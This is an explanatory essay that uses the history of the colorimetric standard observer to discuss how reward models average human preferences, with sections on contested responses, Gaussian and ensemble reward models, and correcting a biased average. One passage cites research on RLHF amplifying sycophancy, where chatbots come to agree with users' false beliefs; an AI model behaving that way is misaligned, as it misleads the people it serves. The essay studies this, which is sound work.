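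Collapse isn't always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that favoring the majority removes noise when votes differ because of random errors. Collapse does more damage when the minority has a lasting preference, because the chatbot almost never gives those people the response they want.

A collapsed chatbot does not necessarily give more contested responses, because in theory a reward model should steer it away from them. A response that beats its rival with 95% of the vote scores 2.9 higher, while one that wins with 60% scores only 0.4 higher, so training should favor the response with broad support. This works only if the reward model gives contested pairs smaller margins, which the models in *Diverging Preferences* failed to do.

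*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes when optimization makes chatbots more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any feature of a response. Under weak optimization, a feature becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average. When a developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among the top scorers.

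Contested responses could be over-represented among the highest averages because their average quality is harder to estimate. Suppose a developer collects four grades for each of sixteen responses. All raters would grade eight of them 5, while half would grade each of the other eight 9 and half would grade it 1. The first eight always average exactly 5. Each of the others averages more than 5 if at least three of its four grades are 9s, which happens 31% of the time. At least one of the eight does so 95% of the time, so a developer who picks the response with the highest average almost always picks a contested one. With many more grades per response, the winner's apparent lead would shrink toward zero.

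A reward model learns from many similar responses at once, so the effect should be weaker than in this example. It would still occur if the model's errors were larger for contested responses. Relatedly, Zou and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in an average rating grows with the disagreement among raters.

Their experiments come closest to a direct test. They compared rules for choosing among a fixed set of responses, and the rules that accounted for disagreement reduced it while keeping average quality competitive. But people's ratings already varied substantially across the original candidates. The experiments show that a developer can select less contested responses, but they don't show that selecting for the highest score produces more contested ones.

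No published study seems to have directly measured whether optimizing against a reward model favors responses that raters disagree about. An experimenter could select the highest-scoring response from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, have many people grade each selected response, and check whether grades of the same response vary more as the number of candidates increases. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to worry about this effect but not to assume it occurs.

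### Searching a test set for contested cases

Color scientists can calculate where people are likely to disagree. Trumpy, Andersen and colleagues (2023) did this for two cinema projectors in *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays*. For each color, they calculated the light each person in a dataset would need to have the same cone response that the original color produces in an average observer. The more these lights differed, the more people would disagree about the color. Repeating the calculation for many colors gave a map of likely disagreement, which was particularly likely for bright whites and grays on the laser projector. The map changed with the dataset, because a set of 151 modeled people varied more than one based on 51 people's color matches.

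Korchagin and colleagues note that their own search can also run in reverse, to find pairs of lights that match for the standard observer but look as different as possible to individuals. A developer could look for the equivalent in a reward model's test set. The developer would have to collect new judgments, since no set of measured preference functions can predict how 151 people would grade an arbitrary response. One way to do it is:

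1. Choose prompts of several types, including unclear requests, creative tasks and requests that some chatbots refuse. Generate four responses to each, choosing two at random and two for their high scores from the reward model.
2. Ask 40 people to grade every response on the same scale. Record who gave each grade, and have everyone grade a few responses again some days later.
3. Divide the raters at random into a search group and a test group of 20 each.
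4. List the pairs of responses to the same prompt whose reward scores differ by less than 0.1, which means a predicted vote share between 47.5% and 52.5%. Rank them by how much the spread of grades differs between the two responses in the search group. The top of this list should resemble the equal-mean example.
5. Make a second list of pairs for which the reward model predicts a clear winner but the search group splits almost evenly.
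6. Check the top pairs on both lists with the test group, and report only its results. Use the repeated grades to estimate how much of the spread comes from raters' own inconsistency.

The test group matters because a search through hundreds of pairs will turn up some that look contested only by chance. With 20 raters, a vote share near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the search can find sharp divisions but can't distinguish a 50% share from a 60% share. Comparing the randomly chosen responses with the high-scoring ones would also give a first indication of whether selecting for high scores favors contested responses.

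For 100 prompts, the procedure requires 16,000 grades before repeats, or $8,000 at the 50 cents per rating in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. A model can narrow the search. *Diverging Preferences* trained one to predict the probability of each grade from 1 to 5, and treated responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s as divisive. Given one contested pair and one with high agreement, the model identified the contested pair about 65% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and ordinary reward models did slightly worse than that.

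The researchers then used this model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge grades chatbots' responses to real requests. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to refuse and 8 had an unclear request. In all 21 refusal cases, the judge preferred the response that complied. In 6 of the unclear cases, a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in 5 of them. A developer who screens prompts this way should also have people grade a random sample of the prompts that the model didn't flag, because a model that is right 65% of the time will miss many contested cases.

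## Describing the spread around the average

A manufacturer who wants to know how much people will disagree about a color needs more than the standard observer, but few have a set of individual color-matching functions. Color scientists therefore tried to describe the spread in a standard form, first as one extra observer and later as a simulated population. Researchers have recently begun similar work on reward models, but votes contain much less information about the spread than color matches do.

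### An observer who differs by a typical amount

In 1989 the CIE published a standard deviate observer, which its vocabulary defines as an observer whose color-matching functions deviate from the standard ones in a specified way. These deviations are meant to produce differences typical of those between real people with normal color vision.

A manufacturer takes two samples that match for the standard observer and recalculates their tristimulus values with the deviate observer's functions. The resulting color difference is an index of observer metamerism. The method comes from the CIE's *Special metamerism index* (1989), which presents it as a basis for deciding how close a color match needs to be.

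In the mismatch integral from the previous section, each person has their own δ(λ), the gap between that person's color-matching function and the standard one. The deviate observer provides one published δ(λ) for everybody.

Averaging the gaps doesn't produce a typical one, because positive and negative gaps cancel, leaving the mean observer again. Adding one standard deviation at every wavelength would describe a very unusual person, because someone above average at one wavelength may well be below average at another. One statistical analysis found that four patterns of deviation were enough to reproduce the variances and covariances among twenty of Stiles's observers. In *Formulation of a standard deviate observer by a nonlinear optimization technique*, Ohta (1985) instead used numerical optimization to find a single observer that predicted the average mismatches those twenty people would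 see. Ohta also chaired the committee that wrote the CIE's report.

An index based on a single pattern of deviation can miss other kinds of disagreement. Suppose the deviate observer's function is 0.02 above the standard one at 600 nm, 0.02 below it at 620 nm and the same everywhere else. Suppose also that two samples match for the standard observer because one reflects one unit more light than the other at both wavelengths and less elsewhere. The two deviations cancel, so the index is zero. But a person whose function is 0.02 above the standard at both wavelengths, and equal to it elsewhere, would see a mismatch of 0.04.

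The CIE's deviate observer also seems to differ too little from the average. *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model* (Asano, Fairchild and Blondé, 2016) cites three studies that found it significantly underestimates real variation. One is the experiment in which twenty people matched prints and transparencies to a screen. *Quantification of Metamerism and Colour Constancy* (Kuo, 1995) collected judgments of 76 pairs of wool samples and derived a new deviate observer that predicted these judgments, and another researcher's data, better than the CIE's did. Even an improved deviate observer gives only one number for each pair of samples, so a manufacturer can't use it to work out what fraction of customers would notice a mismatch.

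### When one person varies as much as a group

For some tasks, no deviate observer would help. In *Effect of observer metamerism on colour matching of display and surface colours*, Oicherman, Luo and colleagues (2008) studied people matching colors on a computer display to physical samples some distance away, as is done in industries that color surfaces. Leaving lightness aside, one person's matches varied practically as much as matches by different people. Differences in color-matching functions contributed significantly to the variation only for neutral colors. They concluded that the deviate observer does not apply under these conditions. They suggested that the variation depends on how finely people can distinguish colors, and that a color-difference formula with adjusted coefficients could describe it.

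This is nearly the opposite of Nimeroff and colleagues' estimate that error accounts for only 3% of the variance in color matching. The different tasks probably explain much of the gap. The halves of a split disk touch, so even a slight mismatch is easy to see, while a match between a screen and a separate sample is less precise. People's eyes differ just as much in both tasks, but in the second, each person's own inconsistency is large enough to hide those differences.

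The spread in preferences may also depend on the task. Raters who compare two short answers side by side could be more consistent than raters who grade long answers one at a time, so a developer should be careful when applying a spread measured in one format to the other.

### Building observers from measured parts

Asano and colleagues replaced the single deviate observer with a method for generating as many observers as a user needs. They started from the CIE's 2006 model of the average eye, which calculates the sensitivity of each cone class from a person's age and the size of the visual field. At each wavelength:

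cone sensitivity = absorption by the cone pigment × 10^(−lens density − yellow pigment density)

They then allowed eight quantities to vary between people: the densities of the lens and of the yellow pigment over the central retina, and the density and peak wavelength of each of the three cone pigments. With all eight at their average values, the model gives the CIE's average observer for that age and field size.

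The yellow pigment, for example, has an average density of 0.35 in a 2° field at the wavelength it absorbs most, so it lets through 10^(−0.35), or 45%, of the light. The standard deviation of this density across people is 36.5% of the mean. Densities one standard deviation above and below the mean are 0.48 and 0.22, which let through 33% and 60% of the light.

To simulate a person, a program picks an age, draws the eight deviations at random from normal distributions, and calculates the resulting color-matching functions. A manufacturer can repeat this 10,000 times and count how many simulated customers would notice a mismatch.

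Age alone would not produce a realistic population, because it explains only about half of the variation in lens density. Smoking and diabetes also affect the lens, and the density of the yellow pigment depends partly on diet, since the body cannot make the pigment. Nobody had quantified these causes well enough to model them separately, so Asano and colleagues used the random deviations to represent them.

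### Why the published deviations were too large

The simulation needs a standard deviation for each of the eight quantities. Asano and colleagues collected published estimates and averaged their variances. They found many studies of the lens and the yellow pigment, but very few of the cone pigments. For the peak wavelength of the long-wavelength pigment, they had one study of seven eyes with a standard deviation of 5.2 nm and one of six people with 2.1 nm. Averaging the two variances gives a standard deviation of 4.0 nm.

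Observers simulated from these figures varied more than real people. Asano and colleagues therefore adjusted the figures to fit the results of 75 people who had each made five color matches three times. The simulated spread came closest to the real one when they multiplied the figures for the lens and yellow pigment by 0.98 and all the figures for the cone pigments by 0.50.

| Standard deviation across people | From published studies | After fitting |
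|---|---|---|
| Lens density | 19.1% | 18.7% |
| Yellow pigment density | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Density of long- and medium-wavelength cone pigments | 17.9% | 9.0% |
| Density of short-wavelength cone pigment | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| Peak of long-wavelength pigment | 4.0 nm | 2.0 nm |
| Peak of medium-wavelength pigment | 3.0 nm | 1.5 nm |
| Peak of short-wavelength pigment | 2.5 nm | 1.3 nm |

The published spread for cone pigments probably included measurement error as well as differences between people. If a laboratory measures each person a few times with an imperfect instrument, repeat error and instrument error widen the spread of its results. Variances add, so a true standard deviation of 9.0% and a combined error of 15.5% would produce the published 17.9%, and about three quarters of the published variance would be error. The lens and yellow pigment lie in front of the cones and are easier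 to measure, which is consistent with their figures hardly changing.

The fit does not prove this explanation. A single multiplier scales all six cone-pigment quantities, so it cannot show which of the published figures were too large. The program also draws the deviations independently, so the simulated people would vary too much if some deviations tend to offset each other in real eyes.

Asano and colleagues then tested the model on data they had not used for fitting. For another 76 people who made the same five matches, it predicted a standard deviation of 7.91 CIELAB units, 22% above the measured 6.49. Its prediction was 15% too high for 113 people who matched a yellow light with a mixture of red and green, and 5% too low for 49 of Stiles and Burch's observers.

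The errors are larger than these averages at particular wavelengths and colors. The predicted variance differed significantly from the measured variance in 72 of 105 comparisons for the Stiles–Burch observers and in 9 of 10 for the group of 76. Asano and colleagues argue that the model is still useful in practice. For the 76 people, the prediction was off by 1.42 units, about as much as one person's matches vary between repeats.

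### A mean and a deviation for each response

Developers can't build raters from separately measured parts, so they have to infer the spread of preferences from judgments of responses. One approach is a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s. It assumes that the value raters place on the response follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with that mean and deviation. The predicted vote share is then:

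P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The formula comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published on paired comparisons in 1927.

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a deviation of 1. The predicted share for A is Φ(1/√2), or 76%. If we double all four numbers, the top and bottom of the fraction both double and the prediction is still 76%. Adding 10 to both means doesn't change it either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise votes cannot determine the level of the means, or the joint scale of the means and deviations.

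Neither the Bradley–Terry model nor the Gaussian model determines the overall level of the rewards. The Gaussian model also leaves their scale undetermined, because it tries to learn the amount of noise, which the Bradley–Terry model fixes in advance.

A developer could rank several responses to one prompt by their mean minus a multiple of their deviation without knowing the scale. Doubling every mean and deviation would preserve the order, as well as the ratio between any two deviations. Comparing different prompts is harder because raters choose between responses to the same prompt, so the scale could change from one prompt to the next without affecting any predicted vote. A deviation of 2 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem would not show that raters disagree more about the medical answer.

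Votes can also fail to reveal the ratio. When two means are equal, as in the previous section's example of an uncontroversial response and a divisive one, the formula gives 50% whatever the deviations are. Comparing both responses with a third can help. Suppose two responses have means of 0 and deviations of 1 and 3, and a third has a mean of −1 and a deviation of 1. Against the third, the first would get 76% of the vote and the second only 62%.

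When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the network has to estimate each standard deviation using patterns across many prompts. This did not work well when Fang and colleagues trained Gaussian models on votes alone. The estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and the models performed about as well as Bradley–Terry models.

### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

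Fang and colleagues' solution is to add judgments of single responses. They set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and record whether each response's value reaches them. A developer might call the lower threshold "acceptable" and the upper one "excellent". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgments in which a response passes each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then:

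s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments pass a response at the lower threshold and 16% at the upper one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the deviation is 2/2 = 1 and the mean is −1 + 1 = 0. If a second response has pass rates of 69% and 31%, z₁ and z₂ are 0.5 and −0.5, so the deviation is 2 and the mean is again 0. Votes between the two responses would split evenly, but their pass rates at the two thresholds show that judgments of the second are more spread out.

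| Pass the lower threshold | Pass the upper threshold | Mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |
| 98% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 49% | 0 | 40 |

The thresholds of −1 and 1 are a convention, like the two wavelengths Wright used to set his units. Thresholds of −10 and 10 would make every deviation ten times as large. But because every prompt has the same thresholds, a developer can compare the deviation for a medical answer with the deviation for a poem.

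The last row of the table shows a weakness of the Gaussian. If half of raters love a response and half hate it, nearly everyone who finds it acceptable also finds it excellent. A Gaussian can reproduce this only if it is extremely wide. With a standard deviation of 40, it predicts that 40% of judgments would pass the response even at a threshold of 10, which may be far above how good any rater thinks the response is. Collecting judgments at a third threshold would reveal the poor fit.

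Preference datasets often lack threshold labels, so in their experiments on these datasets, Fang and colleagues used labels from models rather than people. The scores came from either a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek models, which graded each response on six qualities such as factual correctness and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so the lowest quarter of responses failed both, the middle half passed only the lower one, and the top quarter passed both.

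Each response had a fixed pair of labels from a single AI judge rather than pass rates from a group of people. The fitted deviation may partly measure how hard it is to predict that judge's labels, so it is weak evidence of how much people disagree.

The threshold labels made the reward models more accurate. A small model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data was 78.7% accurate on the RewardBench benchmark without them and 79.9% to 83.8% accurate with them, depending on the judge. Some of this gain probably came from the judges' ability to identify good responses, since the Skywork model scores 93.1% on the same benchmark. Fang and colleagues also tried choosing among a chatbot's responses by a low percentile of the fitted distribution, which penalizes responses with a large deviation. A separate reward model, used to evaluate these choices, gave them higher scores.

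A simulation gives better evidence that the method can measure a spread. The simulated threshold labels came from the same distributions as the votes, and the model recovered both the means and the deviations.

A developer could ask people the two threshold questions. With 40 people per response, a deviation of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.15. The result would mix lasting differences between people with each person's inconsistency, as the published figures for cone pigments do, so some raters would need to answer twice to separate the two. It would also include differences in how strictly people interpret "acceptable".

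### Several reward functions in place of one

A deviation shows how much raters disagree about a response, but not whether the people who like one response also like another. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread with an ensemble, a set of complete reward functions whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A, the functions that score A higher must have a total weight of 0.6.

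In practice the match is approximate. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared gap between the two shares averages at most ε. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

They compare ensembles with a single function that only picks a winner. When raters split 60/40 in favor of A, that function effectively predicts 100% for A, so the squared gap between its prediction and the actual vote share is 0.4², or 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model can express the same split with a score difference of 0.41, so developers don't need an ensemble just to predict vote shares. The advantage of an ensemble is that each of its functions gives a consistent ranking, which a developer could use to train a separate chatbot.

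An ensemble can be fairly small. Halpern and colleagues prove that 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are always enough, which is 25 functions for a typical gap of 10 points and 100 for a gap of 5.

The proof works by drawing k raters at random and using each one's complete preferences as a reward function. If a share p of all raters prefers A, the share among the k raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some choice of k raters must do at least as well as the average. The required k doesn't depend on the total number of raters or responses. By the same argument, seventeen people, the number Wright and Guild measured, could represent any population's votes with a typical gap of at most 12 points.

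Finding a calibrated ensemble is much harder, since nobody has any rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even with a single prompt, a limited list of responses and the exact vote share for every pair.

Some sets of vote shares cannot come from people with consistent rankings. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 270%. Longer lists of responses have many more conditions like this one, and no known algorithm can check them all efficiently.

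Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that adds one function at a time. If 60% of raters prefer A and the first function scores A higher, the prediction for A is 40 percentage points too high. The algorithm trains a second function on this error, which pushes that function toward B. It then adjusts the two functions' weights, ideally to 0.6 and 0.4 for this pair, and trains a third function on the errors that remain.

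Tests of the method covered four datasets, one of which used ten reward models as voters. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had lower errors than any single function that only picks winners could achieve. The improvement tapered off at around six functions.

Because each pair gets few votes, the measured errors are larger than the true ones. If the true share is 60% and four raters vote, the observed share has a variance of 0.24/4 = 0.06, so even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would appear to have an error of 0.06. This adds the same amount to every ensemble's error, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

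The functions in an ensemble ranked responses differently, but the differences could be mild. Halpern and colleagues published the response that each of five functions scored highest for the question of whether the Bible is based on facts. All five responses were cautious and neutral, differing mainly in length and emphasis.

An ensemble could also include a function with extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove limits on the total weight of such functions and on how much calibration suffers if a developer removes them. For β of 2 or more, functions that disagree with raters more than about β times as often as the best possible function have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). This limit on weight is of little use when raters are very divided. In MultiPref, the majority's average share is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with about 37% of votes. Setting β to 2 gives a limit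 of 100%, which rules out nothing, and β cannot go much above 2.7 because no function can disagree with more than 100% of votes. Removing extreme functions could also remove the preferences of a real minority.

### What anonymous votes cannot show

A calibrated ensemble reproduces the votes, but its functions may not correspond to any real group of raters. Consider two pools of raters who rank three responses from best to worst:

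| | Half of the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First pool | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Second pool | B, A, C | C, A, B |

Every pair splits 50/50 in both pools, so anonymous votes on pairs look the same. But B is nobody's favorite in the first pool and half the raters' favorite in the second. A developer who wanted to offer two responses that include everyone's favorite should choose A and C for the first pool but B and C for the second. An ensemble with the first pool's rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the second pool's votes, but would lead the developer to choose the wrong pair for that pool.

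Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation and look for any calibrated ensemble, without trying to recover the true groups. They note that pairwise data also cannot show how many people would rank a response first among three or more, as in this example.

Knowing which votes came from the same person would distinguish the two pools, because raters who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the first pool but prefer C to B in the second. Repeating the same question would not help, because every rater in the example is perfectly consistent. Linked votes are not always enough, however. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that pairwise preferences cannot identify the distribution of preferences among different kinds of raters, and that this requires rankings of three or more responses. Asking each rater to rank A, B and C would also distinguish the two pools.

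Color scientists have not had this problem with Stiles and Burch's data because each observer matched lights across the whole spectrum. The data therefore show how a person's deviation at 450 nm relates to their deviation at 600 nm, and researchers need that relationship to find typical patterns of deviation. To do something similar for preferences, a developer would need rater IDs and many raters who judge the same sets of responses.

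## Correcting an average that is wrong

Describing the spread around an average is of little use if the average is wrong. Color scientists identified a serious error in the 1931 observer within twenty years and have since published several better averages. The 1931 observer is still the most widely used, largely because changing a shared scale makes old and new measurements hard to compare. Developers who replace a reward model have the same problem comparing old scores with new ones.

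### An eye that sees too little violet

Smith and Pokorny report that the 1931 observer gave poor estimates for lights with continuous spectra. The cause was the 1924 brightness curve V(λ), which underestimates the eye's sensitivity to violet. Li, Hanselaer and Smet (2021) report in *Impact of Color-Matching Primaries on Observer Matching* that at short wavelengths the CIE's curve follows the least sensitive, and so least plausible, data available at the time.

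In 1951 Judd, who had printed the 1931 tables for American users, proposed a correction. He raised ȳ(λ), which is identical to V(λ), at wavelengths below 460 nm and slightly adjusted the chromaticity coordinates.

| Wavelength | ȳ, 1931 | ȳ, Judd | z̄, 1931 | z̄, Judd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 nm | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 0.0679 | 0.2799 |
| 420 nm | 0.0040 | 0.0175 | 0.6456 | 1.0622 |
| 440 nm | 0.0230 | 0.0379 | 1.7471 | 1.6064 |
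| 460 nm | 0.0600 | 0.0600 | 1.6692 | 1.2880 |
| 480 nm | 0.1390 | 0.1390 | 0.8130 | 0.7552 |

At 400 nm, ȳ is about eleven times as high for Judd's observer as for the 1931 observer. The function z̄ also rises in the violet, but it falls from 440 nm onward. For both observers, a white with equal power at every wavelength has equal X, Y and Z, so more Z from the violet must be offset by less from the rest of the blue.

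This offsetting hides the error for some lights. Summed over the full tables, the Z value for that white is only 0.7% higher for Judd's observer, but Z is 23% lower for a narrow band at 460 nm and 65% higher for one at 420 nm. A maker of white paint would hardly notice the difference, but a maker of displays with narrow blue primaries would.

Correcting the average also changed the eye it describes. Smith, Pokorny and Zaidi found in 1983 that Judd's observer has less pigment in the lens and more yellow pigment over the retina than the 1931 observer.

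Vos revised ȳ again below 410 nm in 1978 and published a full set of amended color-matching functions. The CIE recommended the amended brightness curve as a supplement in 1988, but it never standardized Judd's or Vos's color-matching functions.

### Why industry kept the old functions

Vision scientists used the corrected functions to work out the sensitivities of the cones. Stockman explains in *Cone spectral sensitivities, colour matching functions and individual differences* that no matrix can convert the 1931 functions into real cone sensitivities, because the error in V(λ) affects all three functions.

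Manufacturers mainly need consistent numbers, and a slightly wrong table works as well as a correct one if everyone uses it. Changing the table would also make old records hard to interpret. For the 1931 observer, one unit of light at 460 nm and 2.59 units at 420 nm both have a Z value of 1.67. For Judd's observer, the same two lights have Z values of 1.29 and 2.75. A company that recorded only the 1931 value could not tell which new value was right, but one that had kept the spectra could recalculate its values.

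ISO/CIE's *CIE Standard colorimetric observers* (1991) shows that the committees carefully preserved the old numbers. It lists three differences from the 1931 tables after rounding, all in the fourth decimal place, such as the change in ȳ at 555 nm from 1.0002 to 1.0000. The committees left the much larger error at 400 nm in place. The 2006 edition kept every value and clarified only that the wavelengths apply to light in standard air.

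### A second observer for larger fields

Even a perfect 2° observer would be wrong for a wall or a large piece of fabric. The amounts of the primaries that people need change continuously as the field grows, partly because the yellow pigment is densest near the center of the retina. Stiles and Burch in Britain and Speranskaya in the Soviet Union therefore measured color matches in fields 10° wide.

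The larger field caused two difficulties. The first is that for some colors, observers see a faint blotch wherever they look, which most researchers attribute to the yellow pigment. Stiles and Burch's observers had to ignore it, while Speranskaya used a ring-shaped field with no center. The second is that a 10° field reaches parts of the retina that contain rods. Stiles and Burch used bright lights and chose their primaries to limit the rods' influence, and they corrected the results mathematically. Long and Fairchild say Speranskaya's lights were dimmer, and Li and colleagues think rods probably affected those matches.

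The CIE combined the two sets in a weighted average. Nimeroff and colleagues report that the British data had more weight, and that this weight increased with wavelength for the blue primary at long wavelengths.

Sources disagree about the number of British observers. Nimeroff and colleagues counted 53 across the two groups that used different blue primaries. Webster and MacLeod analyzed the individual matches in *Factors underlying individual differences in the color matches of normal observers* (1988) and counted 49. Li and colleagues and Long and Fairchild also give 49, which is probably right for the published data. Nimeroff and colleagues first presented their analysis in 1959, the year Stiles and Burch's final report appeared, so they may have used an earlier version. Another possibility is that a few people worked with both primaries. ISO/CIE gives a total of 67 observers, which would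 fit 49 from Britain and 18 of Speranskaya's 27. The discrepancy hardly affects the mean, because four extra people who were all one standard deviation above average would raise the mean of all 53 by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The CIE did not require the new functions to agree with V(λ), so the 1964 observer avoids the old error in the violet. But this also means that its Y value, unlike the 1931 observer's, is not proportional to luminance, the standard measure of brightness.

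The CIE introduced the 1964 observer as a supplement, recommending it for fields wider than 4° and keeping the 1931 observer for fields of about 1° to 4°. Existing specifications stayed valid, and nobody had to recalculate old data. But users now had to state which observer they meant, and the standard changed abruptly at 4° even though the eye's response changes gradually with field size.

### Thornton's challenge

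These revisions all assumed that experimenters can convert matches made with one set of primaries into matches for another. Thornton (1990), in *Matching lights, visual response, and the painfully subhuman CIE standard observers*, argued that this conversion had never been valid. If so, measuring more people more accurately would not be enough, because functions measured with one set of primaries would not predict matches made with others.

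Li and colleagues describe the experiments that followed, in which Thornton had people match lights in a 10° field using three sets of primaries. He then used the 1964 functions to calculate the colors of the matched lights. Lights that look the same should have the same calculated color. The differences were smallest with primaries at 452, 533 and 607 nm, and large when a primary was near 414, 500, 570 or 677 nm.

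Rods were an obvious suspect. Thornton repeated the experiment with a field about twice as bright, and the errors were just as large.

The CIE set up a committee to investigate, with Thornton among its members. The committee's simulations showed that the same person has to repeat each match several times to reduce random error. Thornton's data did not include these repeats. Random error matters here because a conversion between primaries depends on only three matches, one for each primary, and a mistake in any of them affects the converted values across the spectrum.

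Three laboratories then collected repeated color matches. Additivity, the law behind the conversion, held at luminances of 300 and 30 candelas per square meter but failed at 3. Rods may explain the failure in dim light.

The committee did not resolve an inconsistency between two experimental methods. Experimenters can ask people to match a white, as Thornton did, or to match single wavelengths, as Wright did. The CIE acknowledges that the results disagree even in bright light with repeated matches. *The properties of multiple CMF determinations* (2004) proposed a mathematical way to reconcile Thornton's functions with those of Stiles and Burch.

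Li and colleagues' own experiment supports part of Thornton's criticism. They asked 54 people to match a gray card using eight sets of three narrow-band primaries. None of the CIE's functions predicted the matches accurately. Even with the two sets of 10° functions, the average error was 0.0087 on a chromaticity scale where people notice differences of about 0.0033. The errors were especially large with a violet primary at 404 nm.

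All the functions did fairly well with primaries at 636, 521 and 447 nm, which are close to the ones Wright, Stiles and Burch used. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why the functions worked, although people's eyes may also differ least at those wavelengths. There is good evidence that prediction errors depend on the primaries, but much weaker evidence that conversion is wrong in principle, since noise, rods and the method of matching could all contribute to the errors.

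### Functions with settings for age and field size

In 2006 the CIE published functions that describe the average sensitivities of the cones. Stockman gives the conversion from Stiles and Burch's 10° matches. For the cones most sensitive to short wavelengths, it is:

sensitivity = 0.0106 ḡ(λ) + b̄(λ)

Similar sums give the sensitivities of the other two cone classes. The 2006 functions therefore still depend on matches from 1959, but not on the 1924 brightness curve. The model behind them has settings for age and for field sizes from 1° to 10°, and Asano and colleagues later used it to simulate individuals. In 2015 the CIE added a conversion to a new set of X, Y and Z functions.

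Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of observer age and stimulus size*, tested whether the extra settings help. They recruited 30 people aged 21 to 25 and 30 aged 60 to 86. Each person repeatedly judged which of two colored squares differed more from a third. The table shows how far the calculated differences departed from the perceived ones, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The squares were 8.6° wide, and the 2006 model used each group's mean age.

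| Functions | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| 1931, 2° | 81.3 | 39.4 |
| 1964, 10° | 35.5 | 56.0 |
| 2006 model, 2° | 62.4 | 36.2 |
| 2006 model, 4° | 32.7 | 37.4 |
| 2006 model, 8.6° | 36.8 | 27.8 |
| 2006 model, 10° | 38.2 | 28.7 |

The 1931 observer was by far the worst for the younger group but did fairly well for the older one. Huang and colleagues think this is because an older lens absorbs more short-wavelength light, so a function that underestimates sensitivity to violet happens to suit older eyes.

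With the correct field size, the 2006 model worked best for the older group. For the younger group, the 1964 observer and the model with the wrong setting of 4° both did better. In a follow-up with 2.9° squares, the correct setting was not the best for either group, though only seven people from each took part. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is generally better than the older standards but does not capture the effects of age and field size properly. They chose colors on which the model predicted that young and old would disagree, so the differences between functions are probably larger than in everyday use.

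Li and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the 1964 functions and the 2006 ones for 10° fields. People who already use the 1964 observer would therefore gain little accuracy by switching to the 2006 functions, but people who use the 1931 observer for large fields could gain a lot.

### What changed and what stayed fixed

Few industries have switched from the 1931 observer. Baker, Esposito and Livingston (2022), in *The Limits of a 'Standard' Observer*, write that lighting companies rarely use the 1964 observer and have barely begun to adopt the 2015 functions. They attribute the 1931 observer's dominance to inertia. The International Color Consortium's *Recommendations on calculation of tristimulus values* (2025) confirms that the 1931 observer remains the standard in graphic arts and in the consortium's own color management system. The current edition of the CIE's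 standard specifies only the 1931 and 1964 observers.

| Revision | Evidence behind it | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judd and Vos, 1951 and 1978 | Poor estimates for real lights | ȳ from 460 nm upward | Used in vision science |
| 1964 observer | Matches change with field size | The 1931 tables | Second standard |
| 2006 and 2015 functions | Better knowledge of the cones | Stiles and Burch's matches | Published, but little used |

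The CIE never replaced the 1931 observer with a corrected version. Each new set of functions has its own name and date, so people can report exactly which set they used. CIE (2019) publishes the 1964 functions as a data file with a permanent identifier and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a value.

### Finding out why a reward model's average is wrong

Li and colleagues' analysis shows how to distinguish a wrong mean from spread. Their observers' matches varied, but that alone did not make the functions wrong. They also calculated the standard error of the group's average match, which for 54 people is about a seventh of the standard deviation. Even allowing for that error, the average was clearly off target with several sets of primaries. Measuring more people would have made the average more precise without bringing it closer to the target.

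A developer can start correcting a reward model's average by collecting new votes on a fixed set of response pairs from the people the model is meant to represent. If the model predicts that 70% of them will prefer one response and only 55% do, the average is wrong.

The average could be wrong because of the wrong rater pool, a drift in raters' judgments or a change in their instructions. The developer can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. In this invented example, each row has 2,000 independent votes on the same pairs of short and long answers.

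| Raters | Instructions | Share for the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters, before training | Original | 70% |
| Original raters, today | Original | 69% |
| Original raters, today | Current | 61% |
| Users, today | Current | 55% |

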